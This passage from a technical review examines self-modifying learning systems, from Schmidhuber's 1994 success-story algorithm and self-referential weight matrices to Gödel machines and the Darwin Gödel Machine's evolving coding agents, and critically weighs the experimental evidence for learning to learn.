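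*Learning to learn with active adaptive perception*, a 2019 paper that reimplemented the system, offers a more ordinary explanation for the jumps in its learning curve. The instructions are so elementary that the system has to find a long sequence of them before it can make much use of its inputs. This may be right in general, but it poorly fits one of Schmidhuber's own runs, in which he repeated the maze with corrupted and unreliable inputs. The best trial stayed at 50 or 51 steps for more than 500 million time steps. In the next 100 million, it improved 13 times and reached 20, and by the end of the run, at 1.5 billion, it had reached 18. That beats the best trial with good inputs, although this run was 50% longer. The system probably relied little on its inputs and learned a nearly fixed sequence of moves, which is enough when every trial starts from the same field.

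### The strength of the 1994 evidence

The difference between 12,637 and 79.7 steps is too large to be luck, so the system did learn. The experiments do not show how well it learned compared with other learners, because Schmidhuber reports no results for any others. He also reports no averages over repeated runs, and says he intended the experiments as case studies, not as a statistically significant evaluation. He concedes that on many toy tasks a conventional algorithm with some built-in knowledge would be faster, and that another choice of instructions can cut computation time from a day to minutes.

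The run without self-modification is also a weak baseline. With IncP and DecP switched off, the probabilities never change, so the system behaves randomly throughout its life. This removes the stack, the test and every other form of learning along with self-modification. A more informative baseline would have kept the stack and the test, and drawn the changes from a fixed random source. Kirsch and Schmidhuber's 2022 hill-climbing comparison was of this kind. Without such a baseline, one can't tell how much of the improvement came from the system's control over its own changes and how much from keeping whichever changes happened to precede faster reward.

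In 1997 Schmidhuber and colleagues tested the rule separately from self-modification and renamed it the success-story algorithm. It could now undo changes made by any learning method, and it ran at chosen times instead of after every instruction. One method they tested it with, an adaptive form of universal search, raised the probabilities of the instructions in each successful program. The search had to find increasingly distant goals in a 23 by 23 maze, and it carried its probabilities over from one set of goals to the next. With each version at its best learning rate, the search took 1.82 million steps without the rule and 873,000 with it. At the end, 63 changes were still in force with the rule, against 996 without. They also kept a simplified version of the 1994 instruction language, in which the system waits for several rewards before each test, so that a change no longer fails merely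 because no reward has arrived yet. *Reinforcement learning with self-modifying policies* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Schraudolph, 1997) gave systems that use such a language their lasting name.

The maze result is good evidence that undoing changes can help, at least when an earlier goal has biased the search too strongly. In the same work, several forms of Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, failed on a larger maze, but plain universal search did best there, without the rule or any self-modification. The self-modifying version did solve a task involving two cooperating agents, keys and doors, which Q-learning variants had not solved. Over four simulations, the average trial became 60 times shorter.

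A small undated program, cybertronai's *ssa-bias-transfer-mazes*, gave a less favourable result with an ordinary learner on four tasks in a 5 by 5 maze. Over ten runs, the learner solved 83% of late trials with the rule, 70% without it, and 100% when it started from scratch on every task. The program also had to wait at least 200 steps before testing a change, because otherwise the drop in reward at the start of each new task cleared the stack. These mazes are so easy to relearn that earlier experience helps little, so the result is weak evidence against the method on harder tasks.

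### Changes that look useful by chance

In the first two million steps of the variable experiment, the system made almost 46,000 changes to its probabilities, and 49 of them remained on the stack. With so many changes, some useless ones will happen to come just before a good period. Repeated checks remove many of these, because a change stays only while it keeps its advantage. But some remain, and a useful later change can protect a harmful earlier one.

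For example, suppose a system earns an average reward of 0.10 per step until time 1,000, when change A lowers the expected rate to 0.08. By luck, the next 500 steps bring in a reward of 55, or 0.11 per step, so the system keeps A. At time 1,500, change B raises the rate to 0.20. By time 3,500, the average since A is 455 / 2,500 = 0.18, compared with 0.16 over the system's whole life. A therefore appears to have helped, although the system would do better without it.

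Schmidhuber anticipated this objection. He accepts that the system never has proof that a change caused the improvement that followed, and that a seemingly useful change may be a fluke. His extreme example is being punished tomorrow for having scratched one's ear ten years ago. Without complete knowledge of the environment, he argues, a learner can only assume that what has worked so far will continue to work. He adds that keeping a useless change need not be catastrophic. Such a change typically survives because later, useful changes have more than made up for its effects, and the system can still reverse it with further self-modifications.

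This is a reasonable answer to the worry that lucky changes will ruin the system, since in the example reward is still coming in faster than ever. But it also means that a place on the stack does not show that a change helped. Schmidhuber writes that the variable experiment ended with 132 self-modification programs, each more "useful" than all the previous ones, but "useful" here means only that reward came faster after each one. He could have measured the effect of luck by letting IncP and DecP make entries on the stack without changing any probabilities, and counting how many entries survived. His later Gödel machine instead required a proof that a change would help.

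The rule also becomes slow to undo old changes. Schmidhuber observed that it hardly ever undid anything older than the ten most recent useful programs, and he described the oldest entries as extremely safe. This is partly because the earliest changes only had to beat a low average reward, about 1.4 per 1,000 steps in the variable experiment. Even if all reward had stopped at the end of that run, the average since those changes would have taken about another 12 billion steps to fall that low.

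### Did the system learn to learn?

The most direct evidence for the claim that the system improved its own learning comes from the contents of the stack. At one point in the variable experiment, the stack held 167 changes. Five of them had altered the probability of IncP in program cell 14, and eight had altered the probability of EndSelfMod in various cells. Schmidhuber suggests that one may interpret such entries as "learning how to learn". He dates this count to time 80 million, but the stack had only 131 entries at time 400 million and 185 at the end, so the actual time was probably 800 million.

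These 13 changes did affect later self-modification, but chance would have produced at least as many. IncP and EndSelfMod are two of the 19 values a cell can take, so if values had been picked at random, about 18 of the 167 surviving changes would have involved one or the other. Schmidhuber gives the two counts as examples, so there may have been other relevant changes, such as to DecP. Five changes to the same value in the same cell are more striking, although he notes that many of the surviving changes were concentrated in a few cells.

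He also does not say whether the five changes made IncP more likely or less likely. The system made 36,729 changes in its first million steps, 9,045 in its second, and about 4,000 per million by time ten million. One of the main things it learned seems to have been to change itself less often, which saves time and protects a program that already works. This changes the learning algorithm, but it resembles lowering a learning rate more than discovering a better way to learn. The frequency of changes later rose again, to 6,600 per million around time 400 million, and the results don't explain why.

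The 1997 experiments with the simplified language are similar in this respect. Schmidhuber and colleagues gave the system a sequence of functions to learn, from x + y to (x + y − z)⁸. After about 100 million trials, it computed the last one almost perfectly. They estimated that random search would need about 10¹⁷ trials. But each of the last three functions needs only one more squaring than the one before, so much of the help came from the order of the tasks. The system executed about 500,000 self-modifications, and about 200 remained in force. It modified itself more often soon after the start and less often near the end, when there was little left to learn. Schmidhuber and colleagues take this as a sign that it had learned when to modify itself, but admit that it is "quite difficult" to find out how much it used self-modification to improve self-modification.

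Whether the 1994 system learns to learn depends on the definition. A note to the 1997 paper reserves the term for learners that measure how early learning affects later learning, and use the measurements to select learning strategies. The 1994 system meets that condition by design, because the reward since a change includes the effects of all later changes. If the term instead requires learning to get faster, as in Kirsch's description, the results do not show that this happened. In the variable experiment, the average reward rose from 1.4 to 10.5 in the first ten million steps, then took another 290 million to reach 18.2. Some slowing is natural as the reward approaches its maximum of 30, so these figures do not rule out better learning. A clearer test would have been to give the system a new task at the end of its life, and compare it with a copy in which only the probabilities of IncP,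 DecP and EndSelfMod had been reset to their starting values.

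## What later self-modifying networks showed in experiments

The 1993 papers contain no experiments. Almost thirty years later, Irie and colleagues built a network that rewrites its own weights and trained it on image classification and video games. As in 1993, gradient descent adjusts only the initial weights. The main change from the 1993 design was to drop the binary addresses.

### A matrix that sets its own training examples

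Irie and colleagues instead used the more compact interface of 1991, which changes a whole matrix by an outer product (written ⊗). Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber had shown in 2021 that such networks are closely related to the Transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. They also introduced DeltaNet, in which a slow matrix turns each input into a key, a value, a query and a learning rate. The key and value serve as a training example for a fast matrix, which is updated so that its output for the key moves towards the value. This error-correcting update, called the delta rule, dates from 1960.

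DeltaNet's slow matrix stays fixed after training. Instead of stacking another network above it, Irie and colleagues used a single matrix W for everything:

y, k, q, β = Wx

v = Wφ(q), v̄ = Wφ(k)

W ← W + σ(β) · (v − v̄) ⊗ φ(k)

Here y is the output, k the key, q the query and σ(β) the learning rate, as in Kirsch and Schmidhuber's later variant. The function φ turns a list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1.

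In a made-up example with two inputs and one output, W has six rows and two columns. The input is (1, 0), so multiplying W by it gives the first column of W.

| Row of W | Before | v − v̄ | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| y | 0.2, 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.35, 1.05 |
| k₁ | 1.1, 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.95, 0.25 |
| k₂ | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| q₁ | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| q₂ | 1.1, 1.1 | 0 | 1.1, 1.1 |
| β | 0, 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.15, 0.85 |

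The key (1.1, 0) gives φ(k) = (0.75, 0.25), the query (0, 1.1) gives φ(q) = (0.25, 0.75), and the learning rate is σ(0) = 0.5. For the y row, v is 0.8 and v̄ is 0.4. Multiplying the difference by the learning rate gives 0.2, which φ(k) divides into 0.15 for the first column and 0.05 for the second. If the same input arrives again, the output is 0.35 instead of 0.2. The learning rate, which sets the strength of the next update, has risen from 0.5 to 0.54, and φ(k), which determines where that update writes, has changed from (0.75, 0.25) to (0.72, 0.28).

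A layer with 32 inputs and 32 outputs has 97 × 32 = 3,104 weights. The 1993 scheme would need a 12-bit address and 3,104 steps to change each weight once, whereas here a single step can change nearly all of them. The gradient is also more useful at the start of training. When the key is close to zero, each of the 32 columns gets about 1/32 of the change, so the gradient can be used to determine which columns matter. The narrow addressing function of 1993 provided almost no such information.

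The disadvantage is that the weights cannot change independently, even over many steps. Substituting v and v̄ into the update gives

W ← W · [I + σ(β) · (φ(q) − φ(k)) ⊗ φ(k)]

where I is the identity matrix. After any number of steps, W is therefore the initial matrix times some 32 × 32 matrix, which has only 1,024 entries. A row whose entries are all equal, such as q₂ in the example, can never change. In practice Irie and colleagues use four learning rates, one each for the rows that produce y, k, q and β, and this loosens the restriction because each group of rows gets its own multiplier.

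They also placed these layers among ordinary feedforward layers, behind an image-processing network. The self-modifying layers fit the strict definition of self-referential, but the network as a whole does not, because the weights in its other parts do not change after training.

### New image classes and a change of task

In few-shot classification, a network receives a few labelled images from each of five classes that were not in its training data, then has to classify another image from one of those classes. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Omniglot consists of handwritten characters and Mini-ImageNet of colour photographs. DeltaNet is the most useful comparison because it learns from the examples by the same delta rule as the self-modifying network but cannot change how it learns.

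| Accuracy (%) | Omniglot, 1 example per class | Mini-ImageNet, 1 example | Mini-ImageNet, 5 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-modifying matrix | 97.4 | 47.0 | 61.4 |
| DeltaNet | 97.2 | 47.0 | 62.7 |
| LSTM | 96.3 | 46.6 | 59.0 |
| SNAIL, a general sequence model | 99.1 | 45.1 | 55.2 |
| HyperTransformer, built for few-shot learning | 96.2 | 53.8 | 67.1 |

The self-modifying matrix learned new classes without any outside update to its weights. It did no better than DeltaNet, though it needed fewer trainable parameters on Mini-ImageNet (3.6 million against 5.5 million). Irie and colleagues also reported that some training runs never did better than chance.

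In a second experiment, the network classified a stream of images and received each correct label one step late. After 74 steps, the images switched from one dataset to the other.

| Accuracy (%) | Mini-ImageNet first | Mini-ImageNet second | Omniglot first | Omniglot second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 50.7 | 50.4 | 92.2 | 92.2 |
| Self-modifying matrix | 53.5 | 53.3 | 92.3 | 92.9 |

After the switch, the self-modifying matrix reaches 53.3% accuracy against DeltaNet's 50.4%, which Irie and colleagues take as evidence of rapid adaptation. The matrix does adapt, as its accuracy on Mini-ImageNet rises from 21% for the first image of each class to 46% for the second and 58% for the tenth. But its lead over DeltaNet is just as large when Mini-ImageNet comes first, before any switch. The lead therefore seems to come from learning Mini-ImageNet better in this format rather than from coping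 better with the switch.

The two orders also give a rough test of learning to learn within a sequence. If learning one dataset improved how the network learns, it should do better on each dataset when that dataset comes second. It does no better on Mini-ImageNet and gains 0.6 points on Omniglot, with no figures for the spread between training runs. This is weak evidence against a higher level of learning, since handwritten characters and photographs have little in common and a sequence of two tasks is very short.

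### Switching off self-modification in games

The reinforcement learning experiment used ProcGen, a set of video games with automatically generated levels. One network trained on six games together for 300 million steps, using 200 levels of each. Irie and colleagues tested it on 600 new levels of each game. The scores are averages over three training runs, scaled so that games with different points systems count equally.

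| | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward network, no memory | 22.5 | 16.4 |
| LSTM | 28.3 | 15.7 |
| Self-modification removed | 27.0 | 15.3 |
| Self-changes erased every 50 steps | 28.5 | 16.1 |
| DeltaNet | 35.0 | 18.6 |
| Self-modifying matrix | 34.6 | 20.0 |

Removing self-modification lowers the score on new levels by almost a quarter, although the number of trainable parameters hardly changes. Memory alone does not explain the difference, because the LSTM has memory and does no better than the feedforward network. The self-modifications also have to last, since erasing them every 50 steps removes most of the benefit.

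These comparisons show that changing weights during a game helps, but not that there is a further benefit from changing how those weights are updated, because DeltaNet gets most of the benefit with a fixed slow matrix. Its score on new levels is 1.4 points lower, but the standard deviations are 1.7 and 1.8, so the difference could easily be chance.

Most of the gain came from two games, Bigfish and Starpilot. In Bigfish, the raw score on new levels was 9.0 with self-modification and 4.7 without it. When Irie and colleagues trained networks on Bigfish alone, the two versions did about equally well. Self-modification thus seems most useful in Bigfish when the same initial weights are used for several games. DeltaNet scored 7.8 in the six-game setting, so here too most of the benefit comes from changing weights at all.

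Another experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the added self-modification. Irie and colleagues replaced DeltaNet's fixed slow matrix with a self-modifying one and trained both versions on four games in which the player sees only a small area. On the training levels, the self-modifying version scored 59.0 and the original 51.8. On new levels, the scores were 38.5 and 38.0, a difference far smaller than the variation between runs.

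In the six-game experiment, the network also made little use of its control over its learning rates. All four stayed between 0.50 and 0.65, although they could take any value between 0 and 1. The network could still have changed how it learned through the keys and queries, which are much harder to interpret.

### What self-reference adds to DeltaNet

The self-modifying matrix differs more clearly from DeltaNet on some tasks. In *Practical Computational Power of Linear Transformers and Their Recurrent and Self-Referential Extensions*, Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2023) tested networks on simple artificial languages. One task was parity, which means telling whether a string has an odd or even number of 1s. They counted a string as correct only if every prediction in it was right. DeltaNet got 97.3% of strings right at the lengths it had trained on, but only 11.8% of longer ones. The self-modifying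 matrix got every string right in both groups.

A plausible reason is that the key and learning rate in a DeltaNet layer depend only on the layer's current input. In the self-modifying matrix they also depend on the changes that earlier inputs made to the matrix, so it can treat the same symbol differently in different situations. But a DeltaNet that receives its own previous output as an extra input also solved parity perfectly, and so did an LSTM. Self-reference makes up for a weakness of DeltaNet, but ordinary recurrence is simpler and does so equally well on these tasks.

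Self-modifying networks can also be trained to forget less when they learn new tasks. Networks that learn task A and then task B often lose much of what they learned about A. In *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms*, Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2023) found that self-modifying networks also forget A within a sequence if their training does not penalise it. They changed the training objective to test the network on A after it learned A, and on both tasks after it learned B. Gradient descent then found initial weights from which the network modified itself in ways that preserved more of what it had learned about A.

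On Split-MNIST, a standard test with handwritten digits, the resulting networks did better than hand-designed learning algorithms and earlier learned ones that also stored no old examples. This is good evidence that a self-modifying network can acquire a useful learning algorithm. The researchers focus on accuracy and forgetting, though they mention that one could also measure whether earlier learning speeds up later learning.

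### Self-modifying memories in larger models

In *Nested Learning* (2025), Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues applied the idea to language models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, citing both the 1993 and 2022 designs. They replaced the single matrix with several small networks, which they call memories. One stores content, and the others produce the keys, values, learning rates and retention factors (how much of the old memory to keep). Each memory also computes its own training target. All of them change as the model reads text.

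Changing the learning rule after every word would make training slow, because each step would have to wait for the previous one. Behrouz and colleagues therefore divide the text into chunks and wait until the end of each chunk to update the memories that control learning. This lets much of the computation run in parallel, but the model revises its learning rule less often.

Their full model, Hope, combines these memories with feedforward layers that update at several slower speeds. At 1.3 billion parameters, it reached a perplexity of 14.39 on Wikipedia text, compared with 15.60 for Titans, an earlier model by some of the same researchers. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Hope differs from Titans in both components, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from self-modification.

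| Version of Hope | Perplexity | Reasoning accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 12.24 | 58.1 |
| Fixed way of producing keys | 13.77 | 56.9 |
| Fixed way of producing values | 13.90 | 55.1 |
| Fixed way of producing queries | 12.19 | 57.4 |
| No layers with slower updates | 13.04 | 57.3 |

Fixing the keys or values makes the predictions worse than removing the slower layers does, which is the best evidence so far that a model benefits from changing how it learns while it reads. However, Behrouz and colleagues give one number per version, with no repeated runs, and do not test a fixed learning rate. The query result is hard to interpret because they describe the design as already using a fixed matrix to produce the queries.

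The paper's results on learning new classes and two new languages come from existing Llama language models with slower-updating layers added. These models use ordinary attention instead of the self-modifying memories, so the results do not test those memories.

*VisionHOPE* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller effect in an image model with similar memories that change as it scans an image. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, was 82.3% for the full 22-million-parameter version, 81.9% with the key and value memories fixed, 82.0% with the learning-rate and retention memories fixed, and 81.7% with all four fixed. The content memory kept learning in every case. A changing learning rule therefore added 0.6 points, slightly less than the 0.7 gained by scanning the image in four directions instead of one. Again, the paper reports only one accuracy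 figure for each version.

Peng and colleagues also ran into instability. The memories set the size of their own updates, so a change that makes them larger can lead to even larger changes. Training failed until they limited the step size. If the memory retains a fraction α of its old content and the key and value differ by a distance r, the limit is approximately (1 − α)/r. With α = 0.9 and r = 0.5, the limit is 0.2, and a smooth cap reduces a step of 0.3 to about 0.155. They prove that, with this cap and a second limit, no memory can grow in overall size during a scan. The network controls its learning rate only within a rule that it cannot change.

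### Testing for a third level

All these experiments compare a network that can change its learning rule with one that cannot. If the first performs better, this shows that changing the rule is useful, but not that the network also improves how it changes the rule. A network that always changed its rule in the same way could produce the same result.

Testing for a third level would require a control whose learning rule can change, but only by a fixed procedure. Irie and colleagues had already built one, a version of DeltaNet in which a fixed network programs the slow matrix, which in turn programs the fast one. They mentioned it in 2022 but did not compare the self-modifying matrix with it. Behrouz and colleagues also describe a simpler version of their model, in which the memories adapt but do not produce their own targets, but report no results for it.

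The task sequences would also have to be longer, because each extra level needs more tasks before it can help, and the experiment that switched tasks used only two. Irie and colleagues acknowledge that their 2022 experiments cover familiar tasks, and say they intend to design others that specifically measure self-improvement.

In all these networks, gradient descent, an outside procedure, still trains the initial weights. Kirsch and Schmidhuber replaced it with Fitness Monotonic Execution, but only on much smaller problems.

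### The small reimplementation of 2026

cybertronai's program for four Boolean functions has the 1993 paper's title, but its network is closer to the later designs. In each episode, the network sees the four rows of AND, OR, exclusive-or or NAND (the opposite of AND) in random order with their answers. It then has to give the answers itself when the rows appear again. Training takes 3,000 episodes and about five seconds on a laptop.

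The average accuracy of 99.6% in the main run is less impressive than it sounds, because a network that ignored the examples and always gave the most common answer for each row would score 69%. Training and testing also use the same four functions, so the network only has to recognise which one it has been given. In the worst of the eight runs, it answered only 82% of the OR questions correctly.

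cybertronai claims that the network can store the identity of the function only in its weights. The program's own equations contradict this, because its recurrent hidden units can carry the information too. The network does write different patterns for different functions, mostly while it sees the examples, but it may not need them.

The program uses soft pointers and separate fixed parameters, and it also leaves out the 1993 inputs for weight values and errors. It receives correct answers during the examples, and its weights affect its activity in the usual way, without the program having to look them up. It resets the 36 changeable weights to zero at the start of each episode and adds them to a trained set that stays fixed. cybertronai lists most of its changes and explains that they make training easier.

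The page wrongly states that the 1993 paper sketches a small experiment, an error that seems to come from secondary sources. cybertronai says the paper was only partly retrievable and refers readers to Schmidhuber's 2015 survey for a description. The page also places the Amsterdam conference in Brighton. cybertronai still lists a version with discrete addresses, which would be closer to the 1993 design, as future work.

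## How the ideas reached the debate on recursive self-improvement

In recursive self-improvement, a system's improvements make it better at producing further improvements. The best-known argument about where this could lead is older than Schmidhuber's thesis. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1966, often dated 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a still better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

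The section on ultraintelligent machines and their value takes up about four of the paper's roughly fifty pages, and most of the rest deals with memory, meaning and groups of nerve cells. The explosion argument is about what would follow once such a machine exists and doesn't depend on any particular learning algorithm.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, later coined the term "seed AI". *Seed AI*, an encyclopedia entry on the online forum LessWrong, defines it as an artificial general intelligence that improves itself by repeatedly rewriting its own source code without human intervention. Such a system might begin with minimal intelligence, so its starting conditions matter a lot. The idea closely resembles what Schmidhuber wanted in 1987, but people can arrive at similar ideas independently, so citations are better evidence of influence.

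The LessWrong entry cites Lenat's work on EURISKO and Schmidhuber's 2003 paper on the Gödel machine. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky's long paper on what happens when a system reinvests its intelligence in becoming more intelligent, starts from Good's definition. Schmidhuber's paper is therefore the clearest link to the earlier work, since it cites the 1987 thesis, the 1993 Amsterdam paper and the 1994 report. A reader could find these by following the references, but that is a weaker form of influence than direct citation. Neither the 2003 paper nor its 2009 journal version cites Good.

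### A rewrite only after a proof

The 1994 system could not guarantee that the self-changes it kept were useful. By Schmidhuber's own account, this led him to the Gödel machine, which changes itself only after proving that the change is useful. He named it after Kurt Gödel, the logician who showed in 1931 how mathematical statements can refer to their own provability. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a machine that works as follows:

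1. It starts with a program p that has two parts. One interacts with the environment, and any standard reinforcement learning algorithm will do for this. The other searches for proofs.
2. The program contains axioms, the statements that a proof may take for granted. They describe how the hardware changes from one step to the next, the program p itself, the rewards and costs, what the designer knows about the environment, and the laws of probability. They also define the machine's utility, the quantity it is to maximise.
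3. The searcher runs many small programs called proof techniques. Each builds a proof line by line, by adding an axiom or applying a rule of inference, so no invalid line can get in. It also writes a candidate replacement for p.
4. A checking instruction tests whether the last line of the proof is a "target theorem", which states that switching to the replacement at a given time has higher utility than leaving p as it is.
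5. If it is, and the given time has not yet passed, the machine runs the replacement. The replacement can overwrite all of p, including the proof searcher and the axioms.

In the standard version, the utility at any moment is the expected sum of all rewards until the end of the machine's life at time T:

u = E[ r(now) + … + r(T) ]

The target theorem for a switch at time t₁ is then

u(state at t₁, switch) > u(state at t₁, do not switch)

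A program can contain a full description of itself because, as Schmidhuber notes, it can include instructions for printing its own text. The machine can also use what it observes, through an instruction that turns the current contents of part of its memory into a theorem. This is useful because running a program is sometimes the fastest way to find out what it does.

In a made-up example, the machine has a million steps left and earns one reward every 100 steps. Its searcher has just found rewrite A, which would earn a reward every 50 steps but takes 500 steps to install, with no reward in the meantime. If the search continues for another 10,000 steps, it will find rewrite B, which would earn a reward every 40 steps and also takes 500 steps to install.

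| Option | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Never change | 10,000 |
| Install A and delete the proof searcher | 19,990 |
| Skip A, keep searching, install B | 24,837.5 |
| Install A, keep searching, install B | 24,925 |

A version of A that deletes the searcher would almost double the reward, but it fails the test because the program would gain more if left alone to find B. A version of A that keeps the searcher passes by only 87.5. If B were fewer than 1,250 steps away, the program would lose more reward while installing A than it would gain from A.

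To prove the target theorem, the machine therefore needs some information about what its searcher will find, and when, before the searcher finds it. This is the hard part of the design. Schmidhuber points out that the machine only has to show which utility is higher, not calculate either one. The proof may be easy if a change doubles the speed of a routine in the proof searcher and takes negligible time to install.

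### What the optimality theorem covers

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem follows from the same comparison. The Gödel machine switches to a new program only when starting it has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce another one. A system that accepts any improvement can get stuck with a program that no small change improves. The Gödel machine avoids this because the value of not switching already includes every later rewrite the searcher could produce.

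The theorem assumes that someone can write the utility function formally and that the axioms are consistent, meaning they don't lead to a contradiction. The machine cannot verify this consistency itself, since a consistent formal system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. Consistent axioms can also lead to bad results if they are false. An axiom stating that a robot's fuel never runs out need not contradict the others, but a machine that relied on it could prove that a rewrite is useful when it would actually leave the robot stranded.

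"Globally optimal" also means best only among the programs that the machine's own searcher would produce, not among all possible programs. A machine with a very slow searcher could therefore satisfy the theorem without ever changing itself.

Still, the design answers the main objection to the 1993 argument, that the ability to change every level does not guarantee that the changes are improvements. A proof of the target theorem takes into account all the later self-changes that the current change makes possible. Schmidhuber concludes that this collapses all the meta-levels into one.

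Unlike the 1994 system, the machine can change the standard by which it judges changes. It may rewrite its utility function or its target theorem if it first proves that the new version is better according to the old one. This keeps it from adopting a function that gives large rewards for nothing. But it probably also preserves a designer's mistakes, since the machine would accept a correction only if the correction were provably better by the mistaken standard. Schmidhuber also mentions environments where repeating one simple action forever earns the most reward. There, the machine may delete its proof searcher and become "dumb".

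### Missing proofs and slow searches

A Gödel machine has to ignore even a useful change if it cannot prove that the change is an improvement. Gödel's results imply that there are some true statements such a system can never prove, and one can construct environments in which the machine never proves a target theorem. Schmidhuber replies that if there is no proof, humans cannot do much either. But people usually change a program without waiting for a proof. They try the change, measure the result, and then keep or undo the change, as the 1994 system did.

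*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the practical example of a program that writes code with the help of a language model. Whether an extra tool for running tests would help the program depends on how the model was trained and what the task is. Such a tool seems useful, but one that suits one setup may confuse the program in another. It is hard to see which axioms would settle this in advance.

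Even when a proof exists, finding it may take too long. The initial searcher uses a form of universal search. In phase i, it runs every proof technique w whose probability P(w) is at least 2⁻ⁱ, for up to 2ⁱ·P(w) steps. If technique w produces the proof in f steps, the search needs on the order of f / P(w) steps to find it. Schmidhuber calls this optimal because the factor 1/P(w) stays constant as problems get harder.

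The constant can be enormous. Suppose a technique consists of ten instructions, each drawn from 50 equally likely ones, and takes 1,000 steps to run. A computer that executes ten trillion steps per second would need about 113 days to reach it. An eleventh instruction would raise that to more than 15 years. The machine could in principle shorten this search by rewriting its searcher, but the original searcher must first find the proof for that rewrite.

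Schmidhuber did run a related search method, the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, which he proposed the machine could use to reuse earlier proof techniques. In one test, it searched for a program to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs. In his slides *Learning how to Learn Learning Algorithms*, he reports that the search found a general solution of ten instructions in about three days and had applied it to up to 30 disks by the fourth day. The search tested about 94 billion program beginnings. The solution's first few instructions raise the probabilities of instructions from an earlier solution to a different problem, which he estimates made the search a thousand times faster.

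This search did get faster by using its own experience, but it involved no proof about the system's future. A technique for producing such proofs would probably need many more than ten instructions.

Schmidhuber (2009), in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel*, conceded that theorem provers could not yet prove non-trivial theorems in reasonable time without human help at crucial points. He left open which theorems a designer should build in to make the Gödel machine practical. Theorem provers have improved greatly since then, but even a perfect one would need axioms that describe the environment well enough for it to prove anything useful.

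Nobody seems to have built a full Gödel machine. Schmidhuber specified it, apart from a complete list of axioms, but did not run it. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a feasible implementation as elusive until powerful language-model agents became available. But the Darwin Gödel Machine, which it goes on to discuss, does not require a proof, so it is better seen as a different design with a similar aim.

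### Benchmarks in place of proofs

The Darwin Gödel Machine evolves coding agents. A coding agent consists of a language model and a program around it that allows the model to read files, run commands and edit code. Here the agent's task is to edit that surrounding program. The first agent has only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing whole files. Zhang and colleagues then repeat the following steps 80 times:

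1. Choose a parent from an archive of earlier agents. A high score raises an agent's chance, and having many offspring lowers it, but no agent in the archive has a chance of zero.
2. Have the parent analyse the logs of its own test results, propose one new feature and add it to its own code. This produces a new agent.
3. Test the new agent on coding tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems in Python, every agent gets ten tasks. Those that pass this stage get 50 more, and the most promising another 140.
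4. Add the new agent to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The table gives the percentage of tasks solved. Polyglot is a second benchmark, with problems in several programming languages.

| Test | First agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, subset | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| Polyglot, 50 tasks | 14.0 | 38.0 |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2 | 30.7 |
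| SWE-bench, with the newer model Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| SWE-bench, with the model o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| Polyglot, agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2 | 28.9 |
| SWE-bench, agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0 | 24.5 |

The fall from 38.0% to 30.7% on Polyglot is probably due partly to the same kind of luck that affected the 1994 system. Picking the best of many agents by their scores on 50 tasks is likely to select one that those tasks happened to suit. The gain on SWE-bench is much too large for luck alone to explain. The evolved agents could view and edit parts of a file, make several attempts at a task, and use a language model to choose the best attempt.

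Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the first agent made all the changes, so the procedure for changing agents stayed fixed. The agents improved early on, then more slowly. The comparison is good evidence that better agents were also better at modifying agents, and that this helped. As with the self-modifying networks, it does not show a third level.

The archive also mattered. In a version without it, the system always modified the latest working agent, and one bad change made later progress harder. In the full SWE-bench run, two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents. A rule that kept only immediate improvements would have discarded them. This fits the proof by Lu and colleagues that selection for faster improvement needs more than one survivor.

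The language model stays fixed throughout. The agents can change how they use it but cannot retrain it, and its abilities limit what they can do. The same evolved code solved 33.0% of the SWE-bench tasks with o3-mini and 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agents also cannot change the benchmark, the archive or the rule for choosing parents. A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that scores better on coding tasks is also better at modifying code, including its own. The assumption is reasonable, but it depends on the quality of the benchmark. In February 2026, OpenAI reported, after an audit, that leading models had seen some SWE-bench Verified problems in training. Of 138 problems that models often failed, at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions.

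These faults make the absolute scores hard to interpret. They matter less when comparing the first agent with the best one, because both used the same model and faced the same tests. Still, a better agent might be more effective at getting the model to reproduce memorized solutions. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench then doubled the score on Polyglot, which is stronger evidence because Zhang and colleagues consider Polyglot less likely to be in the training data.

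Their account of earlier work cites Good, the 1987 thesis and the Gödel machine as theoretical or conceptual approaches. It lists the 1993 network among "practical approaches", although nobody had run that network. It does not cite the 1994 system, the closest of Schmidhuber's early designs to theirs. Like theirs, that system ran its changes first and judged them by the results.

### Successors up to October 2026

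Several groups developed similar systems around the same time or soon after. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes Gödel Agent, by Yin and colleagues, as the first self-referential agent based on a language model. It reads its current algorithm, measures its performance and changes its own code while running. The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), by Robeyns and colleagues, edits its whole codebase. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), SICA's reported improvement was from 17% to 53% on a random subset of SWE-bench Verified. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools while solving a problem, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026).

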